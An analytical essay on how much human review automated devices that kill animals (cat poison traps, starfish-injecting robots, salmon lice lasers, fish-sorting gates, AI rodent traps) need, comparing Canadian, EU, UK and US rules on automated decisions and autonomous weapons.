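Some of the relevant guidance predates automated killing. In *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control*, Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues (2017) recommend that anyone who controls wildlife set clear, achievable objectives, monitor the results, and minimise both the harm to animals' welfare and the number of animals harmed. They also recommend basing decisions on the specific situation instead of labels such as "pest". A rater who scores a cat's death as zero because the cat is feral is relying on such a label.

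Guidance on conservation technology has focused more on people. *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data* (Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers cameras, drones and other devices that may record people. It applies two tests from human rights law: necessity, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the goal, and proportionality, meaning that the benefits warrant the intrusion. Users must define their purpose first and be willing to decide against deploying the device.

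*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026), a preprint from July, builds on that work and applies necessity and proportionality to AI. Its other six principles cover social impacts, effects on people, consent, transparency and accountability, rights and vulnerabilities, and privacy and data ownership. These mostly protect humans, but the necessity and proportionality tests are easy to apply to animals if "less intrusive" becomes "less harmful". A manager would ask whether a gentler method could protect the same native animals, and whether the expected benefit outweighs both the intended deaths and the likely mistakes. A trap that removes a single cat from a fenced haven has a good chance of passing. One that kills cats in an open forest, where others soon replace them, could fail the second test however accurate it is.

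Sandbrook and colleagues write that a serious conservation problem can justify stronger measures, but they caution that calling something a crisis is a political act that rests on contested values. They also say that anyone who puts a device to a new use should repeat the assessment. For a trap, that would include moving it from the desert to a farm.

Conservation bodies also disagree about which errors to avoid. The Mammal Society's *Use of AI in Conservation* recommends high confidence thresholds, human validation, and precision over recall, because even a few false records of a rare species can badly distort population estimates. The British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues use as their model case, sets its software to catch as many calls as possible and has experts filter the results. Both policies make sense for monitoring, where a person can correct a wrong label later. The survey's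 permissive setting would be dangerous in an armed trap, because nobody can undo a poisoning. Ammar and colleagues accordingly recommend separate thresholds for detecting something and for acting on it.

### Five decisions compared

The table applies the procedure to five cases. The rat is on an island with no native mammals of similar size, and the lookalike pest is a feral cat in an area where Tasmanian devils live. The last two columns give the overall rating under each position in the dispute about targets.

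| Decision to kill | Worst likely mistake | Harm of not acting | If only mistakes count | If the target counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A louse on a farmed salmon, with a laser | An injured salmon | Lice wound the salmon and spread | Low | Low, or medium if lice feel pain |
| A rat in an island reserve | A dead bird of a common species | Rats eat seabird eggs and chicks | Low | Medium |
| A cat near houses | A dead pet | The cat hunts native animals | High | High |
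| A pest that resembles a threatened species | Lost breeding animals in a declining population | The pest harms native animals, perhaps including the same threatened species | Very high | Very high |
| A human being | A dead bystander | In war, perhaps other deaths | Very high | Very high |

Raters would disagree about the louse because they disagree about whether it can suffer. Coghlan and Parker cite evidence that fish and crustaceans can feel pain. Sea lice are crustaceans, but much simpler than the crabs and lobsters that researchers have mostly studied. Even a small chance that lice can suffer matters when so many are shot. If that chance is one in a thousand, a million laser shots would be expected to make as many animals suffer as a thousand shots at animals that certainly can. But a louse's pain may be very slight, and other treatments, such as warm-water baths, can hurt the salmon.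 Having a person approve each shot would add almost nothing, so most raters would probably rate the stakes low and check the salmon for injuries.

Rating a rat's death is a test of whether a rater is consistent. A rat is a mammal and can suffer, so anyone who rates its death well below a cat's should be able to say why. The chance that the cat is somebody's pet is a good reason, though it concerns mistakes and owners. Calling rats vermin only labels them and doesn't justify the lower rating. Raters may also differ over how long the killing will last. A single eradication that leaves an island free of rats scores better than a programme that kills rats every year indefinitely.

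The damage pets do to wildlife doesn't justify a lower rating near houses, though a wildlife manager might argue that it does. That damage doesn't make a pet's death a smaller loss to its owner or give anyone permission to poison the animal. The Biodiversity Council (2026) warned in September that roaming pet cats, like feral cats, harm native wildlife, which is a strong argument for keeping cats indoors.

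The laser trap's high error rate on devils and the species' endangered status together suggest the highest rating for any of the animals, but devils tolerate 1080 well enough that a single misfire would more likely make one ill than kill it. A rater could reasonably lower the rating to high if devils seldom pass the trap twice in a night. An ethicist who counts individuals equally might give this case the same score as the cat near houses, since the species' rarity doesn't make a devil's suffering any worse. A conservationist would find that absurd, and more facts about devils would not settle their disagreement.

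When people disagree about facts, such as how often devils return, they should observe more before anyone arms the trap. When they disagree about values, whoever makes the release decision should write down which view they acted on, because they may later have to defend it.

Hardly anyone would rate killing a person as low-stakes just because the machine had identified the right one. People disagree about whether such a killing can be lawful or justified, and whether a machine should ever carry it out, but they agree that the target's death counts. Someone who counts only the classifier's mistakes when rating the stakes of killing cats therefore needs a reason other than correct identification for treating a cat's death differently.

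## How existing rules tie human review to the stakes

Canada's federal government rates automated decisions on a four-level scale, and the level determines whether a person has to make the final decision. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States also require more human involvement when an automated decision could do serious harm, and the US military has a separate rule for weapons. Lawmakers and officials wrote almost all of these rules to protect people, so few of them would apply to a machine that kills cats.

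### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019 and applies to federal departments. Before a department uses software to make decisions, such as who gets a benefit, it has to fill in a questionnaire that puts the system at one of four levels. The table is based on the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft the government circulated before amending the directive in June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*).

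| Level | Likely effects | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High, difficult to reverse, perhaps ongoing | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

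The 2023 version had the same levels and the same division between Levels II and III, but required no special approval for the lower two. Under the draft, people still check the system's quality at those two levels and can override it. From Level III upwards, people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and one of them must make the final decision. The scale has no intermediate step, such as having a person review only the doubtful cases.

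The effects that count include those on people's rights, health and finances, and on "the ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem". The level can therefore rise because of harm to nature, but not because of harm to an individual animal. A decision that wiped out a local population of bilbies might reach Level IV, while killing a thousand common kangaroos might have little effect on the level.

Officials determine the level by answering 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

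Adding up points like this can hide a grave harm. The questions about impact, which cover reversibility, duration and ecosystems, carry 52 points, and the question about the type of decision carries 8. A system that scored the maximum on all of these and nothing elsewhere would reach 36%, or Level II, and could act without human involvement. No real system would score zero elsewhere, but a poison trap would score low on the questions about data, which carry 55 points and cover such things as personal information and security classification.

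Safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for measures such as consultation and audit trails deducts 15% from its risk score. The score of a system with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, moving it from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but it lets a department replace human review of each case with measures that don't include such review.

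The instructions also tell officials to pick the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. This would be a serious flaw for a trap, because the less its manager knew about which rare animals came past, the safer it would appear.

These rules do not apply to the trap, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the directive to decisions that can affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of "clients", meaning individuals or businesses. Ecosystems presumably count in the assessment only when a decision about a client might damage them. If a department used software to help decide whether a landholder could have a permit for a Felixer, that software would need an assessment, but the software that selects animals to poison would not.

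The guide's rule for when a system counts as new would transfer easily to traps. A department has to treat a system as new if it significantly changes how the system works or which population it affects, though routine maintenance and minor retraining don't count. Under that rule, the firmware upgrades at Sturt that changed how the traps distinguished targets from non-targets would probably have required a new assessment, as would moving a trap from the desert to the rainforest.

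### The EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, describes the two ways a system can enter that class, through a list of sensitive uses or through product safety law.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which covers areas such as biometric identification, hiring, credit, policing and border control. No entry concerns animals. A listed system can still fall outside the class if it poses no significant risk to the health, safety or fundamental rights of "natural persons", the legal term for human beings.

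The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires oversight of systems in the class to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but they do not have to approve each decision. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

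The exception is remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this by the "significant consequences for persons" of a wrong match. But if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration and border control, where a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

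This two-person check covers the case in the Act most like the trap's, because software identifies whoever is in front of a camera and someone then acts on the result. At Sturt, two people would have had to confirm only about ten shots a month, but both would have had to be on call every night.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Units of a model that was on sale before the relevant date can stay exempt until the maker significantly changes its design.

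A cat trap might count as high-risk under the product safety rules. If Thylation sold the Felixer in Europe, the trap would probably count as machinery, and its recognition software would be a "safety component" if a failure endangered "the health and safety of persons or property". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts a misclassification as a malfunction when it leads to a hazardous action, and counts loss of property as harm. Since the law generally treats pets and livestock as property, shooting a pug or a lamb could qualify, but shooting a wild animal that nobody owns would not. Even shooting an owned animal might not qualify, because another clause that lawmakers added in 2026 mentions only health and safety.

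The trap would also have to be a kind of product that needs an independent safety assessment before sale. Even if it met every condition, its maker would not have to follow Article 14 itself, because the 2026 regulation took AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. European law may therefore eventually require human oversight of such a trap, but the purpose would be to protect passers-by and perhaps pets and lambs.

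### Decisions that no person really makes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

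Article 22 sets a single threshold. The right applies only to decisions above it, in which a person should normally take part. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also recommends gradations, with formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter arrangements where it is low.

An automated system can make the decision even when a person gives final approval. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when considering loans, and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose protection, because the agency would owe them no explanation and the bank might not have the information to give one. By the same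 reasoning, if a ranger approved every animal that a trap's software flagged, the software would in effect be deciding.

The Dutch data protection authority issued guidance in July 2025 on what a real human decision involves. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only what went into the algorithm. A reviewer who saw only the trap's photograph could hardly meet that standard, since the photograph doesn't show whether a cat is feral. Penalties can be large where people's data is involved. *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), an article by the vendor Meelo, reports that the authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without real human intervention.

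A 2025 act replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that organisations may make significant decisions this way on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, though stricter rules cover sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, hear their side, and let them obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome.

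The act doesn't specify how much checking makes human involvement meaningful, though it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton, another law firm.

The British approach moves much of the human review from before the decision to after it, and makes it depend on a request. A bank can still reconsider a refused loan at that stage, but nobody can withdraw a dose of 1080 poison once the animal has licked it off.

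Both laws concern data about identifiable people. If a trap's camera photographs a hiker, data protection law could govern the picture, but the trap makes no significant decision about the hiker. The owner of a poisoned pet has a better argument that the laws apply, especially if the pet wore a tag registered in the owner's name. A court would still have to accept that a decision to poison a pet is a decision about its owner.

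### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, their access to services, human health and safety, or infrastructure and other important assets.

The memorandum requires agencies to test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They also have to train its operators and provide human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum does not divide high-impact systems into levels, so each agency has to decide how much oversight is suitable. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing.

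The 2024 memorandum that this one replaced counted serious or irreversible environmental damage among the harms that triggered its safeguards. The 2025 definition omits the environment, so a federal agency that ran cat traps would have to follow the rules only if the traps endangered people or valuable assets. The 2025 memorandum does presume that some work with hazardous chemicals is high-impact, which might cover a trap containing poison, but an agency can rebut that presumption.

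### Lethal force against people

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons without requiring a person to approve every shot, as long as their design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Felixer largely fits this description, though it targets cats rather than enemy soldiers.

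The department deliberately left "appropriate" open. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that human judgement means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. This involvement is close to what a land manager does in a release decision. Under the directive, a weapon should finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack.

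A Canadian official may have to decide personally whether to refuse a benefit, while an American commander need not approve each shot that an autonomous weapon fires. The stakes alone cannot explain this difference. The officials who wrote these rules evidently considered how much time there would be for review as well as how bad a mistake would be, since an application can wait but an incoming missile arrives in seconds. The rules also differ because soldiers may lawfully do things to an enemy that civil servants may not do to an applicant.

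Critics of the American wording wanted a stricter standard. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase came into wide use in the debate without an agreed definition. Its supporters generally mean that someone must know enough about the target, the surroundings and the weapon to judge whether the attack is acceptable, and must be able to cancel it. An attack can include many shots, so even this standard need not require approval of each one.

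Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea a more exact form with two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour has to respond to the reasons that the relevant people have for acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

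A Felixer could satisfy the first condition inside one of Sturt's fenced havens. In the wild training zone, the managers want some cats to remain, but a trap fires at a passing cat however many are left. Its operation therefore matches the managers' reasons for using it only if somebody counts the cats and disarms it before too few remain. The second condition depends on whoever arms the trap. A manager who has signed all the forms may still not understand the trap well enough if they cannot inspect the algorithm and have never seen its record with local animals.

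The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. If the ban on targeting people also covered cats, it would rule out the Felixer, however accurate the device became.

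The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. In 2023 the member states told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", along with limits on targets, duration, area and scale. The group scheduled two sessions in 2026 before the conference, one in March and one ending in early September.

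No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force, but the laws of war still apply to them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York. The vote was not binding, and Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty.

These rules do not protect cats, because they cover attacks on an enemy. A wildlife officer who sets a trap in a reserve is not making such an attack, and an army's poisoning of the cats on one of its bases would presumably count as pest control.

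### The rules applied to a cat trap

The middle column below covers current law. The last column covers the law as it would be if lawmakers gave animals the same protection as people and changed nothing else.

| Rule | Could it reach the trap now? | If animals counted as people |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | No, because a cat is not a client | At Level III or IV, a person would have to approve each shot |
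| EU AI Act and machinery law | Perhaps, because of danger to people or property | Someone would have to be able to monitor, override and stop the trap |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Hardly, unless shooting a pet is a decision about its owner | No shot without a person, unless a law authorised it with safeguards |
| UK law of 2025 | Hardly, for the same reason | The trap could fire, but the animal would have a right to object |
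| US memorandum M-25-21 | Perhaps, if a federal agency ran the trap and it endangered people | The agency would have to provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | A commander could release the trap for a set time and area, after senior officials had approved the model |

Treating animals like people would have very different results under each rule. The Canadian directive would rule out the trap in its present form, if the directive's level descriptions counted for more than its points. The military directive would allow the trap to work much as it does now. The British safeguards would make no sense for an animal, because they all assume that the victim can read a letter.

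### Whether to extend the levels to animals

An argument for extending them runs:

1. A decision needs more human review when a mistake would do grave harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Poisoning the wrong animal does grave, irreversible harm to that animal.
3. The harm does not stop mattering because the victim is an animal.
4. So a decision to poison an animal needs more human review than one that does little harm.

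Anyone who thinks animals matter morally will easily accept the third premise. The more interesting objection is to the first. Canada's directive and the data protection laws exist largely to guarantee people a fair procedure, in which they learn about a decision, hear the reasons and can challenge it. A bilby can do none of these things, so extending the rules to bilbies may seem pointless.

That objection applies to notices and appeals, but not to review before the act, which requires nothing from the victim. If anything, this review matters more when the victim cannot appeal.

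A government could also justify assessing traps without relying on the moral status of animals. People lose something when a trap kills their dog or when a threatened species declines, and Canada already includes damage to ecosystems in its assessments. But an assessment based only on people's losses would leave out animals of common species, and it would not count the death of a feral cat as a harm.

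The practical objections are harder to answer. One is that death is always irreversible, so a literal reading of Canada's levels would give a trap for rats on an island the same level as a trap for cats in an area with Tasmanian devils. The levels would then not help anyone decide which trap needs more attention. Levels for animals would have to depend on other factors, such as how rare the animals at risk are.

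Another objection is that a rule for automated decisions would burden the trap and ignore the alternatives. A poisoned bait is probably less selective, but it has no classifier and so makes no automated decision. If a trap needed a person's approval for every shot and a bait did not, some managers would go back to baits, and more non-target animals might die. This is a strong reason not to copy an AI rule word for word, but a weaker reason against using levels at all, because a government could apply them to every method of killing and set the level by expected harm.

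Such a rule would overlap with pesticide permits and animal ethics approvals, which already govern much of this work. Any duplication would burden small organisations most. Bush Heritage Australia needed twelve months for its risk assessment and permits, and Canada's questionnaire would add 106 questions, including those about safeguards. A regulator could avoid some of this duplication by adding the level to the existing permit instead of creating a second process.

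A separate scale for animals would not take away anyone's right to contest a decision. Some people may still worry that including animals on the scale would weaken the protection of humans. That concern is stronger if the same few officials have to review both kinds of case, because time spent on traps would leave less time for cases about people.

On balance, the Canadian scale's factors suit animals better than its rule on human decisions does. Severity, reversibility, duration and effects on an ecosystem all make sense for a trap, and so does sending riskier systems to more senior people for approval. The sudden requirement at Level III for a person to make every final decision fits much less well, because an animal will not wait for the reviewer and no such requirement applies to bait.

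A conservation agency could borrow the useful parts without new legislation. The Government of Canada already encourages departments to consider complying voluntarily when their systems fall outside the directive. But the agency would need to replace the points with a rating based on the most serious likely harm, and it should assign a higher level when it doesn't know which animals pass the site.

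## Choosing where in the process a person decides

A person can approve every shot, as the upper levels of Canada's directive would require if they covered animals. A person can also decide earlier, when releasing the machine to work alone, or later, by inspecting what it has done. If the machine only catches animals, a person can look at each one before anything irreversible happens. People often combine these arrangements.

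### Approving every kill

During outbreaks, crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral faster than it can grow back. Roboticists at the Queensland University of Technology built an underwater robot, COTSbot, to find the starfish and kill them by injecting them with bile salts. According to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, the robot travels 1.1 metres above the coral, drops 20 centimetres when its software detects a starfish, injects it and climbs back up, all in about five seconds.

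Before the first trial on live starfish, QUT (2015) announced that a human would verify every identification. A boat with a Wi-Fi link relayed the pictures from the robot's cameras, and the researchers confirmed each starfish before approving the injection (Ticha, 2016, *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef*). According to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, once the robot was doing the job well, the researchers let it inject without approval but continued to monitor it.

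Starfish suit this arrangement because they barely move, so a reviewer can take a minute over the picture. Few reviewers would be needed, too. COTSbot carries enough bile salts for about 200 injections in an eight-hour mission, and its designer, Matthew Dunbabin, imagined fleets of up to 100 robots. If every robot used all its injections and each approval took ten seconds, the fleet would need seven reviewers working throughout the mission. But starfish are seldom that easy to find. The Reef Authority reports that divers in the official control programme killed 64,879 of them in 17,528 hours underwater in 2025–26, or about one every 16 minutes. If each robot found starfish at that rate, one person could approve every injection for all 100, not counting false alarms. Getting the pictures to that person would be harder, since COTSbot needed a boat nearby to relay them.

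Divers provide the most thorough case-by-case review, because each diver sees the starfish directly and injects it by hand. The Reef Authority says the programme uses six vessels, each with a team of six to ten divers.

The published figures for the robots come from their makers. QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018) gives an accuracy of 99.4% for RangerBot, COTSbot's smaller and cheaper successor. Smithsonian magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* says COTSbot recognised the starfish 99.4% of the time, which is a different measure. Neither figure measures how often a robot would inject something other than the starfish. Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015), in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, tested an early detector only in a laboratory, by moving a camera over life-size pictures of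 a reef.

The trial with human approval could have supplied the missing error rate. Each injection that a researcher refused because the object was not a starfish was a false positive that did no harm. Dividing the number of these refusals by the number of proposed injections would give the share that would have gone wrong without human approval. Neither Ticha nor Cosmos reports a count.

### Holding the animal before killing it

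Pink salmon are a Pacific species that people introduced to north-western Russia in the twentieth century. Since 2017 they have swum up Norwegian rivers in large numbers every second summer. Atlantic salmon use the same rivers, and many of their populations are vulnerable, so the authorities allow very few losses of native fish (Nasjonal kompetansegruppe for tiltak mot pukkellaks, *Evaluering av tiltak mot pukkellaks i Norge i 2023*, 2024).

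The usual method is to fence off the river and lead the fish into a cage, where people sort them, letting the native fish continue upstream and killing the pink salmon. On the river Tana, workers killed 28,725 pink salmon in six weeks and released at least 3,374 Atlantic salmon, according to Veterinærinstituttet's *Etablering og drift av pukkellaksfelle i Tanavassdraget 2025* (2026). A sorter who mistakes one species for the other can correct the mistake until the fish is killed, and can look at the fish itself instead of a photograph.

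This takes a lot of labour. In *Skader på stedegen fisk i vassdrag med tiltak mot pukkellaks*, Nielsen and Nilsen (2026) reviewed reports from northern Norway and found that one local association checked its trap six to fifteen times a day, between 6 a.m. and 1 a.m. At a trap on the river Etne, where staff remove escaped farmed salmon, Norway's marine research institute (Havforskingsinstituttet) involved about ten people and budgeted roughly four million kroner.

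Two groups have built gates that do the first round of sorting. Simula's *AI-powered Fish Trap to Protect Norwegian Rivers* describes one that lets native fish through and diverts pink salmon into a holding area. The other is the AquaSort, which the American company FISHBIO built with a Finnish partner. A fish enters a chamber, software identifies it using a camera, a door swings towards either the river or a trap box, and an exit gate opens. FISHBIO reports over 99% accuracy in identifying species. If the AquaSort sends an Atlantic salmon to the box by mistake, whoever empties the box can return the fish to the river.

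#### What 99% recall leaves out

In *AI for nature*, Omar, the developer who led Simula's part of the work, reports that the gates caught over 5,000 pink salmon in the summer of 2024, with a recall of over 99%. Recall measures only the share of pink salmon caught, so a door stuck in the position that leads to the cage would have a recall of 100%. If 2,000 Atlantic salmon had also come through that summer, the recall would be the same whether the gates held 20 of them or all 2,000.

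FISHBIO (2026) comes closer to giving the gate's false positive rate, which is needed to work out how many Atlantic salmon it wrongly holds. By the company's own figures, the AquaSort trapped over 97% of pink salmon and reduced the handling of native fish by 94% during three days of standardised testing and 550 fish passages. If that reduction is relative to a trap where people handle every fish, people still had to handle about one native fish in 17, even though the software identified more than 99% of fish correctly. The gap may exist because fish sometimes enter together, and Nielsen and Nilsen report that the prototypes had trouble with larger shoals. If the AquaSort had killed every fish it diverted, it might have killed up to 6% of the native fish.

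#### The limits of holding

A fish that a gate wrongly holds can still be released, but a pink salmon that it wrongly lets through swims off to spawn, and nobody is likely to catch it again. At Repparfjord, where the AquaSort stood in 2025, cameras outside the release hatches recorded 672 pink salmon among the 1,826 fish that reviewers could identify. That looks much worse than FISHBIO's 97%, but the count may include days when the engineers were still adjusting the system.

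Holding animals can also hurt them, so how well a holding step protects native animals depends heavily on the equipment. Nielsen and Nilsen estimate that 15% to 30% of the Atlantic salmon that passed the traps had visible injuries, though fishing nets and predators at sea caused some of these injuries. In the river Reisa, 17 native fish died in a trap. Elsewhere, 14% of the salmon had snout injuries, but workers recorded no more after they padded a corner of the cage. In 2023, workers at 49 traps judged only 0.3% of wild fish too badly hurt to release, whereas researchers had to kill between 18% and 31% of the salmon they caught in one type of sea net.

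### Deciding before the trap is armed

In New Zealand, conservation groups trap the rats, stoats and possums that prey on native wildlife. The ordinary version of the AT220, a self-resetting trap, has killed kākā, a native parrot, so the Kea Conservation Trust advises against using it around kea, a related parrot that likes to take traps apart. The AI version photographs each animal that visits. RNZ's *Predator trapping using AI* (2025) reports that Southern Lakes Sanctuary has set it to arm only when the software's confidence that the animal is a possum or a rodent is at least 80%.

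Nobody approves individual kills. People made their judgement earlier, when the sanctuary tested disarmed traps with captive kea. The software never labelled a kea as a target in more than 2,000 images, and in December 2024 the Department of Conservation allowed people to use the traps in kea habitat. The test provides good evidence about kea, the species of most concern, but it is weaker than 2,000 separate trials because many of the images presumably showed the same few birds. It also provides little evidence about other species.

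A rival device, the Multi-trap, has to identify a target three times, usually with about 95% confidence, before it fires. The software also checks that the animal is standing where the blow will kill it humanely. On Waiheke Island, the traps only collected data on the local wildlife for several months. In that time, the island's stoat manager says in Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?*, the traps never mistook a non-target, such as the flightless weka, for a target.

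A release decision concentrates the work at the start and can save much of it later. In March 2026 the conservation department, DOC (2026), announced its first network of AI traps, on the Heaphy Track, a walking route. It is installing 35 traps around three huts and plans another 40 near two populations of endangered land snails, which rats eat. Rangers will need to check the new traps once a year. The old ones needed a visit every month or every four months, depending on the type, so replacing a monthly trap saves eleven visits a year.

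Those visits were for maintenance, but they also gave a ranger a regular chance to notice a dead bird. With annual checks, a fault that began the day after a visit could kill birds for a year. The sanctuary's traps reduce this danger by sending daily reports with pictures of the animals that visit them. DOC does not mention whether the Heaphy traps do the same. It calls the installation a trial, and anyone judging it will need to know how quickly a person would have learned of a mistake.

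### Inspecting the results

Salmon lice feed on the skin of farmed salmon. Stingray, a Norwegian company, makes underwater lasers that scan passing fish, identify lice with machine learning and fire a pulse of light at each louse. In *Salmon lice survive the straight shooter*, Bui, Geitung and colleagues tested the lasers on a commercial farm with six cages, each holding about 160,000 salmon. They put two lasers in each of three cages and none in the other three.

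When both lasers in a cage were working, they fired about 17,500 to 21,700 pulses a day. If approving each pulse took five seconds, approving them all would take 24 to 30 hours of work per cage per day. Stingray's staff in Oslo decided how long the lasers ran each day, but nobody reviewed individual pulses.

People can check whether the shooting works. Roughly every two weeks, the researchers netted a sample of salmon from each cage and counted the lice. After 54 days, the cages with lasers had 1.26 lice per fish and those without had 1.25. The lasers' record of pulses fired would not have shown this problem. The maker's tests had suggested that nearly every pulse was effective. If that had been true on this farm, the lasers would have removed between 4% and 38% of the lice each day. Some of the lice the researchers examined had burns but were still alive and attached to the fish.

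The researchers also checked whether the lasers harmed the salmon. They found no difference in skin, eye or overall condition between the two groups, and about 1% of the fish died in both. They had to kill the 863 salmon they sampled for this inspection.

Newer evidence is more favorable to the lasers. Worm, Bulla and colleagues (2025) found in *Control of salmon lice through optical delousing in commercial salmonid aquaculture* that Norwegian sites using them in 2023 were half as likely to need another lice treatment in a given week. The lasers may have improved since the earlier trial. But farms that buy them may also differ from other farms in ways that reduce lice, and this kind of comparison can't rule that out as well as an experiment can.

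Inspection afterwards suits the lasers because each shot matters little and later shots can be improved. When an animal has been killed, inspection comes too late for that animal but can still save others. How many more die in the meantime depends on how often someone inspects the results.

### Giving a machine more freedom in stages

COTSbot's developers did not have to choose between approving every injection forever and trusting the robot from the first day. They started with approval and removed it when they were satisfied. The same idea works for machines that act too fast for approval, if they first run disarmed, as the New Zealand traps did. A cautious sequence would be:

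1. The machine identifies animals but cannot harm them.
2. It proposes each kill, and a person approves or refuses.
3. It kills without approval while a person watches and can stop it.
4. It works alone, and a person inspects the results at set intervals.

During the first two steps, the machine's mistakes are harmless and someone can count them. A fast machine has to skip the second step, so most of the evidence has to come from the disarmed period.

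The sequence protects animals only if the machine can fail a step. Developers who have spent years on a robot will want to see it "let off the leash", as Dunbabin put it to Ticha, so it helps if somebody else decides when it moves to the next step. In a Norwegian government competition for automatic salmon gates, a panel of experts had to approve each stage, from the design on paper to the test in the river. Even after the river tests, Nielsen and Nilsen concluded that the 2027 season would probably still depend on sorting by hand.

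Deployment of the reef robots has also been slow. In 2015 QUT planned for COTSbot to be working on its own by that December. By 2018 its successor, RangerBot, was ready for further testing but still needed approvals. The Reef Authority's account of its control programme, updated in July 2026, describes only divers killing the starfish. The delay may have been due more to money or practical difficulties than to caution, but the control programme continued in the meantime.

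A trap that has proved reliable with kea in Queenstown should still be tested disarmed again before anyone uses it near a native species it has never photographed.

### When the animal will not wait

Some animals leave no time for approval. The cat trap needs about a quarter of a second, and a louse rides past the laser on a swimming fish. The argument about what to do then is short:

1. A person's approval can prevent a wrong kill only if it comes after the machine has identified the animal and before it kills.
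2. When the animal passes too quickly, there is no such interval.
3. So the designer has to create one by catching the animal, move the person's judgement to before the animal arrives, or leave the killing to people.

A ranger could also approve kills one animal at a time. The trap would photograph a cat at night, the ranger would approve killing that cat in the morning, and the trap would fire when it came back. This might work for animals that pass often and have distinctive coats. It is a more precise way of judging beforehand rather than a separate option, and it adds the risk that the software confuses the approved cat with another one. Extra automatic checks, like the Multi-trap's three identifications, can also reduce mistakes, but they add no human judgement.

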